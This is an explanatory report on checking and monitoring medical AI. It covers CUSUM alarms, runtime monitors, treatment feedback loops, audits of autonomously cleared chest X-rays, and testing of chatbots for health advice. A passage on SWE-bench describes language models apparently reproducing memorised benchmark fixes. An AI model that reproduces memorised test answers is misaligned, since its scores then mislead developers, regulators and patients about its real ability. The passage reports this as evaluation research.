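The chart keeps a running score $S$, which starts at zero and changes with each true case of sepsis:

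$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + w_t), \qquad w_t = \begin{cases} \ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.405 & \text{if the alert missed the case}\\ \ln(0.70/0.80) = -0.134 & \text{if the alert found it}\end{cases}$$

A miss adds 0.405, the logarithm of 1.5, because misses are 1.5 times as likely at a sensitivity of 70% as at 80%. A hit subtracts 0.134 because hits are slightly less likely at 70%. The score can't drop below zero, so a long run of good results can't hide a later decline. When the score reaches a set height, the chart gives an alarm.

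Since 0.405 is about three times 0.134, staff can add three points for a miss and subtract one for a hit. If the first six cases are a hit, two misses, two hits and a miss, the score goes 0, 3, 6, 5, 4, 7. In a typical month with 20 cases, a sensitivity of 80% means four misses and 16 hits, which lower the score by four points unless it is already near zero. A sensitivity of 70% means six misses and 14 hits, which raise it by four.

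The table gives average results for this points system, calculated for a chart that stands at zero when the decline begins.

| Alarm height | Delay after a fall to 70% | Additional cases missed by then | Time between false alarms at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 47 cases, or 2.3 months | 5 | 11 months |
| 20 points | 70 cases, or 3.5 months | 7 | 2.3 years |
| 25 points | 93 cases, or 4.7 months | 9 | 5 years |
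| 30 points | 118 cases, or 5.9 months | 12 | 11 years |

Lowering the alarm threshold from 25 points to 15 would prevent about four or five missed cases if a decline occurs, but the hospital would investigate a false alarm almost every year. For a serious disease, that seems worthwhile if an investigation takes two doctors an afternoon, but not if every alarm shuts down a useful system.

The chart's main advantage is that it detects large declines quickly. If sensitivity suddenly drops to 40%, a chart with an alarm at 25 points will signal after about 18 cases on average, which takes less than a month. The chart assumes that cases are independent. If a computer failure causes ten misses in one afternoon, the alarm correctly indicates that something happened but provides little evidence about the model's general sensitivity.

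### Too many checks and too few patients

A hospital that runs four checks a month on each of its ten models runs 40 checks a month. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm when the model is working properly, the hospital will get an average of two false alarms a month even if nothing is wrong with any model. Staff who investigate false alarms every month may soon ignore a real one.

Making each check stricter delays detection. If the hospital allows each check a false alarm rate of only 0.125%, it can expect one false alarm in 20 months, but detecting the fall from 80% to 70% would take about 254 cases instead of 109, or more than a year of data. Dolin and colleagues recommend methods that limit the share of all alarms that are false, which usually delay detection less. A hospital can also run fewer checks, reserving strict ones for errors that could injure someone and treating the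 rest as prompts to look more closely.

The hospital can't safely skip checking subgroups, which complicates the choice. Suppose 10% of sepsis cases are in patients with cancer, and the alert's sensitivity for them falls from 80% to 40% while it stays at 80% for everyone else. Overall sensitivity falls only to 76%, and detecting that drop would take about 650 cases, or 32 months. A separate check on patients with cancer needs only ten of their sepsis cases, which arrive in five months.

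But if their sensitivity had fallen to 70%, the hospital would again need 109 cases, which would take four and a half years at two a month. Several hospitals that use the same version could pool their cases, as long as somebody checks that the decline isn't confined to one of them.

Dolin and colleagues also describe a test that looks for a change in which patients the model gets wrong, even if the total number of errors stays the same. They consider it an open problem to identify the affected group once the test finds a change. Searching every combination of age, diagnosis and ward will always turn up some group for which the model seems to have got worse, so the hospital should confirm any finding on new patients.

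### Monitors that reject single cases

All these methods need data from many patients to reveal a decline. A runtime monitor instead checks each case as it arrives and withholds the model's output if the case looks unsafe. The example safety case included one such monitor, the rule that hides a sepsis score if a key input is more than six hours old.

Monitors for images are harder to build. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three kinds on a model that locates the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft:

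- An operational-domain monitor used the aircraft's position and angle to check that it was on a normal approach.
- An unfamiliar-input monitor rejected pictures whose brightness, colour saturation or level of detail was extreme compared with the training pictures.
- A model-behaviour monitor rejected pictures that produced unusual values inside the neural network.

The test used 2,212 computer-generated pictures of 79 runways that the model had not seen before. The model was wrong on 20.2% of them under a strict standard for how precisely it had to mark the runway. The last column of the table, the error rate among the accepted pictures, is calculated from the published figures.

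| Monitor | Model right, picture rejected | Model wrong, picture accepted | Error rate among accepted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| Operational domain | 15.9% | 15.6% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar input | 15.0% | 16.1% | 19.9% |
| Model behaviour | 6.6% | 16.2% | 18.1% |
| All three | 31.1% | 10.5% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors reduced the share of pictures with an undetected error from 20.2% to 10.5%, but they rejected 40.8% of all pictures to do so. The model had been right on three quarters of the rejected pictures. Rejecting the same number at random would have reduced undetected errors to about 12%. Among the pictures that passed, the error rate was 17.7%, only slightly lower than the 20.2% without monitoring.

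The unfamiliar-input monitor was more useful on pictures the researchers had deliberately damaged. The model was wrong on 81.6% of the pictures with the heaviest noise, and the monitor rejected every one. But it also rejected nearly all the pictures with the lightest noise, and the model was still right on 68% of those. On pictures with a moderate frosted-glass blur, the monitor missed most of the model's errors.

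Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors and a small model to illustrate their categories, so better designs may perform much better. They conclude that monitored systems of this kind aren't available often enough for safety-critical use. A rejection protects people only if something safer takes the model's place. A pilot may manage without the model when the runway is visible, but needs another instrument in fog. A hospital whose monitor rejects 40% of scans needs enough radiologists to read those scans.

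### What happens after an alarm

Kore and colleagues list the possible responses to an alarm: re-evaluating the model, retraining it, taking it offline, retiring it or replacing it. They add that institutions need guidance on which to choose. If a hospital waits until an alarm to discuss this, it will keep using a suspect model while it decides.

The plan has to start with a named owner who has the time to review the measurements and the authority to switch the model off without the developer's consent. In the interview study *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, participants commonly reported problems with drift. A responsibility vacuum can easily arise if the developer, the computing department and the wards each assume that another is watching the model. The owner also needs a deputy, because the model can fail while the owner is away.

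The owner and the doctors then agree on thresholds and responses before the model goes into use. For the sepsis alert, they might write the following plan. The numbers are invented, except for the CUSUM heights, which come from the table of delays.

| Trigger | Response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of a day's scores lack a key input | Computing staff repair the data feed, and wards stop relying on the affected scores | Same day |
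| The data test is positive | Doctors review recent cases early, including patients without an alert | Two weeks |
| CUSUM reaches 15 points | Two doctors check whether the recent misses were real and had a common cause | One week |
| CUSUM reaches 25 points | The owner withdraws the alert, and wards switch to the fallback | Same day |
| A wrong score contributes to a serious injury | The owner suspends the alert wherever the same fault could recur | At once |

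The early CUSUM threshold will give a false alarm about once a year, which is tolerable because the response is only a review. Crossing the higher threshold leads to withdrawal, so false alarms there have to be rarer. The last row has no statistical threshold because even one injury can reveal a fault that the hazard list left out, though it can't establish an error rate.

Withdrawing a model can also harm patients. An alert that finds 70% of cases may still help them more than no alert, so when the hospital sets its thresholds, it should compare the weakened model with its fallback, such as a nurse's checklist or a simpler risk score. If the fallback is poor, the hospital should let the model's performance fall further before withdrawing it. It can also withdraw the model only for the affected ward or group of patients. Staff need to practise the fallback, because doctors who are used to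 a model's help may have become worse at working without it, as one colonoscopy study suggested.

Dolin and colleagues raise three objections to using automatic retraining to avoid these interruptions: it needs frequent confirmed diagnoses, it makes it hard to tell which version of the model produced an error, and it can adjust the model to random fluctuations until accuracy drops unnoticed.

How much retesting the model needs before it returns to use depends on what went wrong. If a data feed broke and the model didn't change, the hospital can repeat the stress test for that fault and run the alert silently for a few weeks to confirm that the inputs arrive. If the developer retrained the model, the new version has to meet the original acceptance criteria on patients whose records weren't used to retrain it or look for the fault. That requires another silent trial, which takes months unless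 hospitals using the same version combine their trials. Each hospital should restart its CUSUM at zero on the day the alert returns.

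## How can errors be counted when using the model changes the outcome?

A CUSUM chart adds up correct and incorrect predictions, so the hospital has to know which predictions were right. This becomes difficult once staff act on them. Treatment can prevent the outcome a model predicted, and a patient the model wrongly clears may never have the test that would reveal the mistake.

### When treatment works

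Suppose a model predicts which patients will go into septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by sepsis. It flags 1,000 patients and correctly estimates that each has a 30% risk without treatment. Doctors treat them all, and the treatment halves the risk, so 150 patients go into shock instead of 300. Anyone who compares the predictions with the outcomes will conclude that the model overestimates risk twofold.

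The hospital might then recalibrate the model to predict a 15% risk for such patients. If doctors treat only patients whose predicted risk is above 20%, they will leave the next 1,000 untreated, and 300 of those will go into shock, 150 more than before the recalibration.

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, also use septic shock as an example and describe such a model as a victim of its own success. They point out that the models whose alerts lead to the most effective treatments may look the least accurate. Treatment worsens measured sensitivity as well as calibration. Suppose another 100 patients go into shock without an alert. If nobody were treated, the model's sensitivity would be 300 out of 400, or 75%. If treatment prevents 150 of the cases that the model flagged, the hospital counts 150 out of 250, or 60%, and its CUSUM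 chart may give an alarm because the alert is helping patients.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and trust a bad model. If the true risk had been 15% and the treatment had done nothing, the hospital would also have seen 150 cases among 1,000 patients. Records of treated patients alone can't show whether the treatment lowered the risk or the model overestimated it.

A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Three other scholars replied that a forecaster can in principle find a forecast that comes true after people react to it, if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast.

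The 20% threshold violates that condition. A prediction of 30% leads to a risk of 15%, a prediction of 15% leads to a risk of 30%, and no other prediction comes true either. Suppose instead that the share of patients whom doctors treat rises steadily from none at a predicted risk of 10% to all at 30%. A prediction of about 21% then comes true, because doctors treat 57% of patients and about 21% of all patients go into shock. The model now looks perfectly calibrated, but 214 patients in 1,000 go into shock, compared with 150 when it wrongly predicted 30%. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) warns that calibrated predictions of this kind are not always desirable.

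### Predictions that make themselves true

A prediction can also cause the outcome it describes. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses a model to decide who gets ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Patients with a predicted chance of survival below 10% don't get it. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so doctors withhold ECMO and the patient dies. After the developer retrains the model on such cases, it predicts a 0% chance of survival for similar patients. ECMO may have improved enough to save them, but nobody finds out because none of them receive it. The example is invented, so it shows how this could happen but not how often it does.

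Sometimes a prediction changes only the recorded outcome. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) mention in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* that hospitals may be more likely to readmit emergency patients whom a model has rated as likely to return. A radiologist who sees a model's mark on a scan may likewise record a finding they would otherwise have left out. A developer who retrains on these records treats the model's earlier output as independent evidence.

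Label lag can reinforce errors in the same way. Doctors test a flagged patient at once, while a cancer the model missed may take a year to cause symptoms. If the developer retrains the model after three months and counts everyone without a diagnosis as healthy, the training data will include the patient with the missed cancer as a healthy example, which reinforces the model's error.

### Outcomes that nobody checks

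When a test result influences who gets a definitive examination, error counts suffer from verification bias. Suppose a model flags 1,000 of 10,000 scans, and biopsies find 180 cancers among the flagged patients. Doctors also biopsy 450 of the 9,000 patients whom the model cleared, and find one cancer. Among the biopsied patients, the model found 180 of 181 cancers, a sensitivity of more than 99%. But if the 450 were a random sample of the cleared patients, there are probably about 20 cancers among all 9,000, which would make the true sensitivity about 90%.

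If doctors instead chose the 450 because they had symptoms, multiplying by 20 would overestimate the number of missed cancers. The hospital needs to know why each patient was examined. A bank has an even harder problem with the applicants it rejects, because it never learns whether they would have repaid a loan.

### Adjusting for treatment

One remedy is to monitor only the patients whom doctors did not treat. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that this can work if, among patients with the same prediction and recorded characteristics, doctors' choice of whom to treat is unrelated to any remaining differences in risk. It can also work if doctors' choices do depend on those differences, as long as the resulting bias stays the same over time.

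For example, doctors might treat most patients with a predicted 30% risk of shock but leave the healthiest-looking ones untreated. If 20% of the untreated patients went into shock, the model would appear to overestimate risk. But if the gap between their risk and the whole group's risk without treatment stays at ten points, a rise from 20% to 25% among untreated patients still means a five-point rise for the whole group.

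The bias may change when a model gets worse, because doctors who suspect the decline may rely more on their own judgement. In a simulation where both changes happened at once, the chance of detecting the decline dropped by 30%. Too much trust in the model can also delay detection. When simulated doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, few high-risk patients remained to monitor, and a change concentrated among them took much longer to detect. Feng and colleagues also tried the method on past records, using a model that predicts nausea after surgery. The method raised an alarm for an unchanged version of the model during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated.

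Another remedy gives more weight to untreated patients of a kind whom doctors usually treat. Suppose doctors treat 90% of the 1,000 flagged patients, and 30 of the 100 untreated ones go into shock. Each untreated patient then stands for ten, and the estimated number of cases without any treatment is

$$\sum_{i\in U}\frac{y_i}{1-e_i} = \frac{30}{1-0.9} = 300$$

where $U$ is the group of untreated patients, $y_i$ is 1 if patient $i$ goes into shock and 0 otherwise, and $e_i$ is the probability that doctors treat a patient like $i$. The estimate agrees with the model's 30%, but its 95% interval runs from about 210 to 400. It also assumes that the records contain everything relevant that influenced the doctors, which nobody can verify from the data. And if doctors treat every flagged patient, there is nobody left to weight. Feng and colleagues note that this is more likely the more accurate the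 model is.

A simulation study compared several monitoring methods in twelve situations. Monitoring without any adjustment detected changes fastest when the whole population changed, partly because treatment had already lowered the share of correct alarms, but it was among the slowest in some other situations. The most sensitive adjusted method checked whether the predicted risks were too extreme for any group of patients. Choosing treatments at random sped up detection only when the change affected patients who received the less common treatment. Because the doctors were simulated, these results are weak evidence of how well the methods would work on a ward.

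Balcarcel and colleagues suggest building models that predict the outcome under each treatment. In the septic shock example, such a model would predict a risk of 30% without treatment and 15% with it, and the 150 cases among 1,000 treated patients would confirm the 15% figure. Doctors could still see how much each patient might benefit from treatment. But they can't confirm the 30% figure if they treat everyone, and training such a model requires data from randomised trials or strong assumptions about how doctors choose treatments.

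### A group without alerts

The hospital can avoid most of these assumptions by hiding alerts from staff for a randomly chosen group of patients. The model still calculates their scores in the background. Researchers call these patients a hold-out set, but they are patients currently receiving care, not a held-out test set.

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 high-risk patients are in this group and doctors treat none of them. About 30 will go into shock, which gives a 95% interval for the risk of 21% to 40%. This is enough to reject a true risk of only 15%, but not to tell 30% from 25%. Collecting this evidence leads to about 15 additional cases of shock. If doctors recognise and treat half of these patients without an alert, the number of additional cases falls to seven or eight, but the estimate is then of the risk under ordinary care, not the risk without treatment.

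*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) examines whether hold-out sets do good, avoid harm, respect patients' choices and treat them fairly. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) concedes that using a hold-out set in medicine appears ethically questionable, but argues that hospitals often have no viable alternative, since retraining without one can make the scores worse for everyone. It adds that patients who happened to get a score but no treatment are not an adequate substitute.

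This argument is strongest when nobody knows whether the alert still helps, for instance after a major retraining. It is much weaker after a trial has shown that the alert saves lives, because patients in the group would then bear a known harm for the benefit of later patients. The hospital can reduce the harm by restricting the group to patients near the treatment threshold, where the benefit of treatment is least certain, but it would then learn little about patients at the highest risk.

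Randomising whole wards or hospitals is another option, and it also tests whether the model improves outcomes. However, Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

### Auditing X-rays that no radiologist reads

A model that detects existing disease is easier to check than one that predicts future events, because later treatment can't change what was visible on a scan, and someone can look at the scan again.

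This matters for autonomous reporting, in which a model reports any chest X-ray it classifies as normal without a radiologist reading the image. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) describes its appeal in the United Kingdom, where an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. The Lithuanian company Oxipit has European certification for such a product. British rules still require a person to sign every report, and Oxipit says that legal reasons have kept Leiden University Medical Centre, which uses its software, from moving to fully autonomous reporting.

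Hospitals normally check reports partly through discrepancy audits, which depend on radiologists having read the images. Nash and colleagues point out that hospitals lose these audits once radiologists stop reading the images. They propose that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the model called normal.

If radiologists re-read 1,000 of these images and find two with a missed abnormality, the estimated miss rate is 0.2%, with a 95% interval of about 0.02% to 0.7%. For a hospital whose model clears 20,000 X-rays a year, that means between 5 and 140 patients with missed abnormalities. If the true rate is 0.2%, the radiologists would have to re-read about 4,000 images, a fifth of the year's total, to show that it is below 0.4%.

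The best recent evidence comes from *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026), a silent trial that ran a commercial model on 63,083 X-rays at five British hospital sites over 12 months. The model called 12,422 of them normal, and experts identified 31 clinically significant misses. The published miss rate of 0.05% divides these misses by all the X-rays, including those the model called abnormal, which radiologists would still read. Among the X-rays that would have gone unread, the rate was 0.25%, or one in 400.

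The error count depends even more on the definition of a miss. About 6% of the X-rays that the model classified as normal, or roughly 750, were recorded as abnormal based on the radiologists' reports. Storey and colleagues excluded 412 cases in which software had misread the report, and most of the remaining discrepancies were not clinically significant. The experts reviewed only cases where the model and the report disagreed, so they would not have counted a cancer that both the model and the radiologist had missed.

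*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies of such models. The fourth column below is calculated from the review's figures for five of the studies.

| People examined | X-rays called normal | Abnormal ones among these | Share of cleared X-rays that were abnormal | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General population, Russia | 315,491 | 290 | 0.09% | 99.9% |
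| Visa applicants, United Arab Emirates | 936,252 | 749 | 0.08% | 96.2% |
| General population, India | 1,010,825 | 1,011 | 0.10% | 66.7% |
| Hospital patients, Denmark | 130 | 10 | 7.7% | 99.1% |
| Hospital patients, United Kingdom | 545 | 147 | 27% | 94.5% |

The Indian model missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, but an audit of only the X-rays it cleared would have made it look excellent. Only 0.3% of all the X-rays were abnormal, so even a poor model would have cleared few abnormal ones. The Danish model found 99% of the abnormal X-rays, yet one in 13 of those it cleared was abnormal, because most of the patients had abnormal X-rays. To measure a model's sensitivity, a hospital therefore has to check the flagged X-rays too.

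Vasilev and colleagues conclude that such models are ready for clinical practice. That seems premature, since they rated five of the 11 studies as having a high risk of bias and found only one large study under real-world conditions. It was their own Russian study, in which the model supposedly raised no false alarms in more than half a million X-rays.

The auditors also make mistakes. If a radiologist wrongly sees an abnormality in 0.5% of normal X-rays, an audit of 1,000 will wrongly count about five as misses, more than the two real ones. A second radiologist or a further scan should check each apparent miss. Radiologists also overlook real abnormalities, and a second radiologist may overlook the same subtle ones, just as separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs.

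An auditor who knows that the model has cleared an image may be less inclined to look for a problem. The hospital can avoid this by mixing the audit images with ordinary unread ones. In *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software*, a study of a tool for detecting bleeding in the brain, 30 radiologists looked at each scan before they saw the original report and the tool's output. None checked their own earlier reports. The reviewers in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* did not know which reports a model had helped to write.

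The hospital may want to check high-risk patients more often, but it then has to weight the results. Suppose the model clears 2,000 X-rays of older smokers and 18,000 of other people, and radiologists re-read 500 from each group. They find four misses among the smokers and one among the others. The estimated totals are then 16 misses among the smokers and 36 among the others, or 0.26% overall. Dividing five misses by 1,000 images would give 0.5%, almost twice as high.

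Random audits are much easier to justify ethically than withholding alerts, because nobody gets worse care than they otherwise would. If radiologists re-read the X-rays within a day or so, patients whose abnormalities were missed benefit directly. The main drawback is that audits take up radiologists' time, which is scarce wherever hospitals want autonomous reporting. Audits may also help the radiologists, since Nash and colleagues worry that those who see only abnormal X-rays could lose their sense of what a normal one looks like.

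### Why incident reports can't supply a rate

Hospitals might hope to save that time by waiting for staff to report errors. Nash and colleagues consider this likely to be insufficient, because people report few of the problems that medical devices cause. The expected number of reports is

$$\text{reports} = N \times p \times r$$

where $N$ is the number of X-rays that the model clears, $p$ is its error rate among them, and $r$ is the share of errors that somebody notices, connects with the model and reports. The hospital knows the number of reports and may know $N$, but it can't calculate $p$ without $r$. Five reports from 100,000 cleared X-rays imply an error rate of 0.005% if people report every error, and 0.5% if they report one in a hundred.

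For missed abnormalities, $r$ is probably very low. A patient with a clear report goes home, and a missed cancer may be found a year later at another hospital, where nobody knows that a model read the first X-ray. A legal duty to report errors doesn't help if nobody has noticed the error.

The hospital also cannot safely assume that $r$ stays constant and treat a trend in reports as a trend in errors. Reports may double after a newspaper story even though the model is no worse, or fall as staff lose interest while errors increase. Comparisons between products have the same problem, because the product with more reports may have more attentive users.

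A random audit can show how incomplete the reports are. If it finds a miss rate of 0.25%, the model has missed about 250 abnormalities in 100,000 cleared X-rays. If staff reported five, they reported only about 2% of the misses. The hospital should still investigate each report, because it may reveal a fault too rare for the audit to catch.

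## How should general-purpose language models be tested and monitored?

The answers of a large language model, a program that generates text in response to text, are harder to check than an X-ray report of "normal", which a radiologist can assess by re-reading the X-ray. A model's answer may run to several paragraphs, be partly right, and come out differently the next time someone asks. People already rely on such answers. One in six American adults asks a chatbot for health information at least once a month, according to surveys cited in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026).

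### What changes with a language model

A hospital can test a sepsis model on a year of its own records because the model receives a fixed list of measurements, but chatbot users can type anything. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026) quotes the FDA's view that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to make testing on a representative sample practical. What a user types next also depends on the chatbot's previous answer, so stored conversations with an old model can't show what people would have typed to a new one.

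Most of these products generate their answers partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice on one question 10% of the time. A tester who asks it once has a 90% chance of seeing a safe answer, and one who asks it 20 times still has a 12% chance of seeing only safe answers, since $0.9^{20}\approx 0.12$. Testers therefore have to ask each important question many times, and in different words.

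One general-purpose model can do many jobs. A hospital might use the same model to summarise records, draft letters and answer questions about doses. Good results on letters are weak evidence that it will answer questions about doses correctly.

The company that sells a medical product often doesn't control the model inside it, because it rents the model from a supplier, such as OpenAI or Google, that trained it for general use. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that product developers may know little about the model's training data or design, and that the supplier may change the model on its own initiative. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the supplier's model may also influence what the product refuses to answer and how it formats its output.

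### Contaminated and misgraded benchmarks

Suppliers usually advertise their models with scores on benchmarks, public test sets that many companies use. These scores are weaker evidence than scores on an ordinary held-out test, partly because the test questions may have been in the training data, a form of leakage called contamination. A hospital that trains its own model can keep test patients out of the training data, but suppliers train on text from much of the internet, where benchmark questions and answers circulate.

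If a model has memorised a share $c$ of the answers and would get a share $a$ of new questions right, its score is

$$S = c + (1-c)\,a$$

If a model can answer 70% of new questions and has memorised the answers to 30% of a test, it will score 79%. Nobody can infer the 70% from that score without knowing how much of the test the model memorised.

The grading can be wrong too. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from real faults in open-source software. The model receives a description of the fault and has to fix the code, and automatic tests it can't see check whether the fix works. OpenAI published the set in 2024 after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, so it was checked more carefully than most.

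OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

| Flaw | Problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests demand details that the description doesn't mention | 49 | The tests look for a function with one particular name, so correct solutions that use another name fail |
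| The tests check for additional work | 26 | The description covers one fault, but the tests cover three |
| Other | 7 | |

OpenAI chose the 138 problems from those that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. Faulty tests are one reason for such failures, so the 59.4% share of flawed problems can't be applied to the whole set. If the other 362 problems are all sound, 16% of the benchmark is flawed, and a model that solved all the sound problems but none of the 82 flawed ones would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

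Contamination, by contrast, raised scores. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description didn't clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software version that had introduced it. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem. All three reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some problems. The audit doesn't include an estimate of how many points contamination added to scores, so it is unclear whether the published figures were too high or too low overall.

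OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in which it had found less contamination. OpenAI later audited the benchmark and found serious faults in about 30% of its 731 public tasks, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*.

Medical benchmarks may be no safer from contamination than coding benchmarks. The most widely used, MedQA, consists of questions from medical licensing exams, which models may have seen in training. Medical advice is also harder to test automatically than code. A hospital can avoid contamination by writing new questions and keeping them private, but several doctors must first agree on the answers.

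### When people use the model

Even a clean benchmark with correct answers leaves out the user. Bean and colleagues tested how much this matters with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten new scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a person should consider.

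Each participant had to choose a course of action and name the relevant conditions for up to two scenarios. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three language models or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website. Each group produced 600 responses. The experiment ran from August to October 2024 and used models that were current at the time.

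| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

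The control group chose the right action about as often as the people with a language model, and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The chatbot could name a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but in this experiment it gave its users no measurable advantage over a web search.

The first three rows show where the models' knowledge got lost. When the researchers gave a model the full scenario, it nearly always named a relevant condition. Participants often gave the models less information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message left out important information, though seven of those participants added symptoms later. Many participants also failed to pick the right suggestion. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7% were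 right, so they chose only slightly better than someone picking from the models' suggestions at random.

The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They scored the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. In several cases, the models scored above 80% while participants succeeded less than 20% of the time. They then replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their success at naming conditions in a given scenario was unrelated to that of real people, and their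 success at choosing an action was weakly related.

The participants were reading about an illness they didn't have, and people in pain may search harder or panic. All three models are also two years old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score better on medical benchmarks but don't know whether users would benefit. A supplier who thinks users would benefit can repeat the experiment. It took less than eight weeks, and paying the 1,298 participants £2.25 each cost about £2,900.

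A model of this generation can help people in other circumstances. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Robert Korom and colleagues evaluated a GPT-4o assistant at 15 clinics in Nairobi run by Penda Health. The assistant checked clinicians' records during a visit and warned them of possible mistakes. The study compared clinicians with and without it over 39,849 visits, and independent doctors rated the care. Clinicians who had the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Some of the improvement may reflect better records rather than better care, because the assistant also pointed out gaps in the notes. OpenAI took part in the study. The researchers say the result depended on fitting the assistant into the clinicians' work and actively encouraging them to use it.

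Both studies used GPT-4o, so its benchmark score couldn't have predicted that only one group would benefit. A likely reason is that the Kenyan assistant got its information from a trained clinician, who could judge its warnings. The British participants had to work out for themselves what to mention and what to believe.

### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on how it might regulate medical products that use generative AI (models that produce text or images). The agency stresses on its page for the paper that the document is not guidance and changes no policy.

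The paper rates the risk of each function on two scales. One is how far the software directs events, from giving neutral information, through recommending an action and acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other is how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of its examples:

| | Less harm if wrong | More harm if wrong |
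|---|---|---|
| Software advises | Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether to go to hospital with chest pain |
| Software acts alone | Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection | Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

A developer can't lower the rating by adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm recommendation. Products for patients may get a higher rating than products for clinicians, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. The paper also counts needless referrals as harm, so a chatbot that sends everyone to hospital would not count as safe.

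The FDA bases its approach to testing before sale on the training of doctors. Examiners check a doctor's main skills and then watch the doctor at work, rather than testing every case the doctor might see. The first stage, benchmarking, would cover up to ten skills, including recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty, asking the right follow-up questions, calculating doses and giving consistent answers to rephrased questions. Developers would have to test the finished product as users will see it, not just the supplier's model.

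The second stage, clinical confirmation, would show that the product works under realistic conditions. The paper lists five methods in rising order of rigour:

1. Testing on past inputs from real patients
2. A silent trial
3. Conversations with actors trained to play patients
4. Clinicians' judgement of real cases
5. A study that follows patients forward, sometimes a randomised trial

The higher the risk, the more rigorous the method would have to be, but this order of methods suits some products better than others. A silent trial can test an assistant that reads records, like the one in Nairobi, but not a chatbot, because users can't hold a conversation if they never see the replies. Testing a chatbot with actors works better, but actors know which symptoms matter, and Bean's participants often didn't. For a chatbot aimed at the public, the most relevant evidence comes from an experiment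 in which ordinary people have to decide what to do, and they don't need to be real patients.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper doesn't specify how much evidence each level of risk would require. The law firm adds that formal policy could be years away. The main guidance documents came several years after the FDA's first discussion paper on AI in 2019.

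### Can monitoring replace testing before sale?

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale if the developer monitors the product closely afterwards. The developer might repeat the original benchmarks at intervals, have clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for signs of decline.

Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such products approved, strongly favours the exchange. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of a product on one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company. It says monitoring measures how the product performs in use and continues as the product changes.

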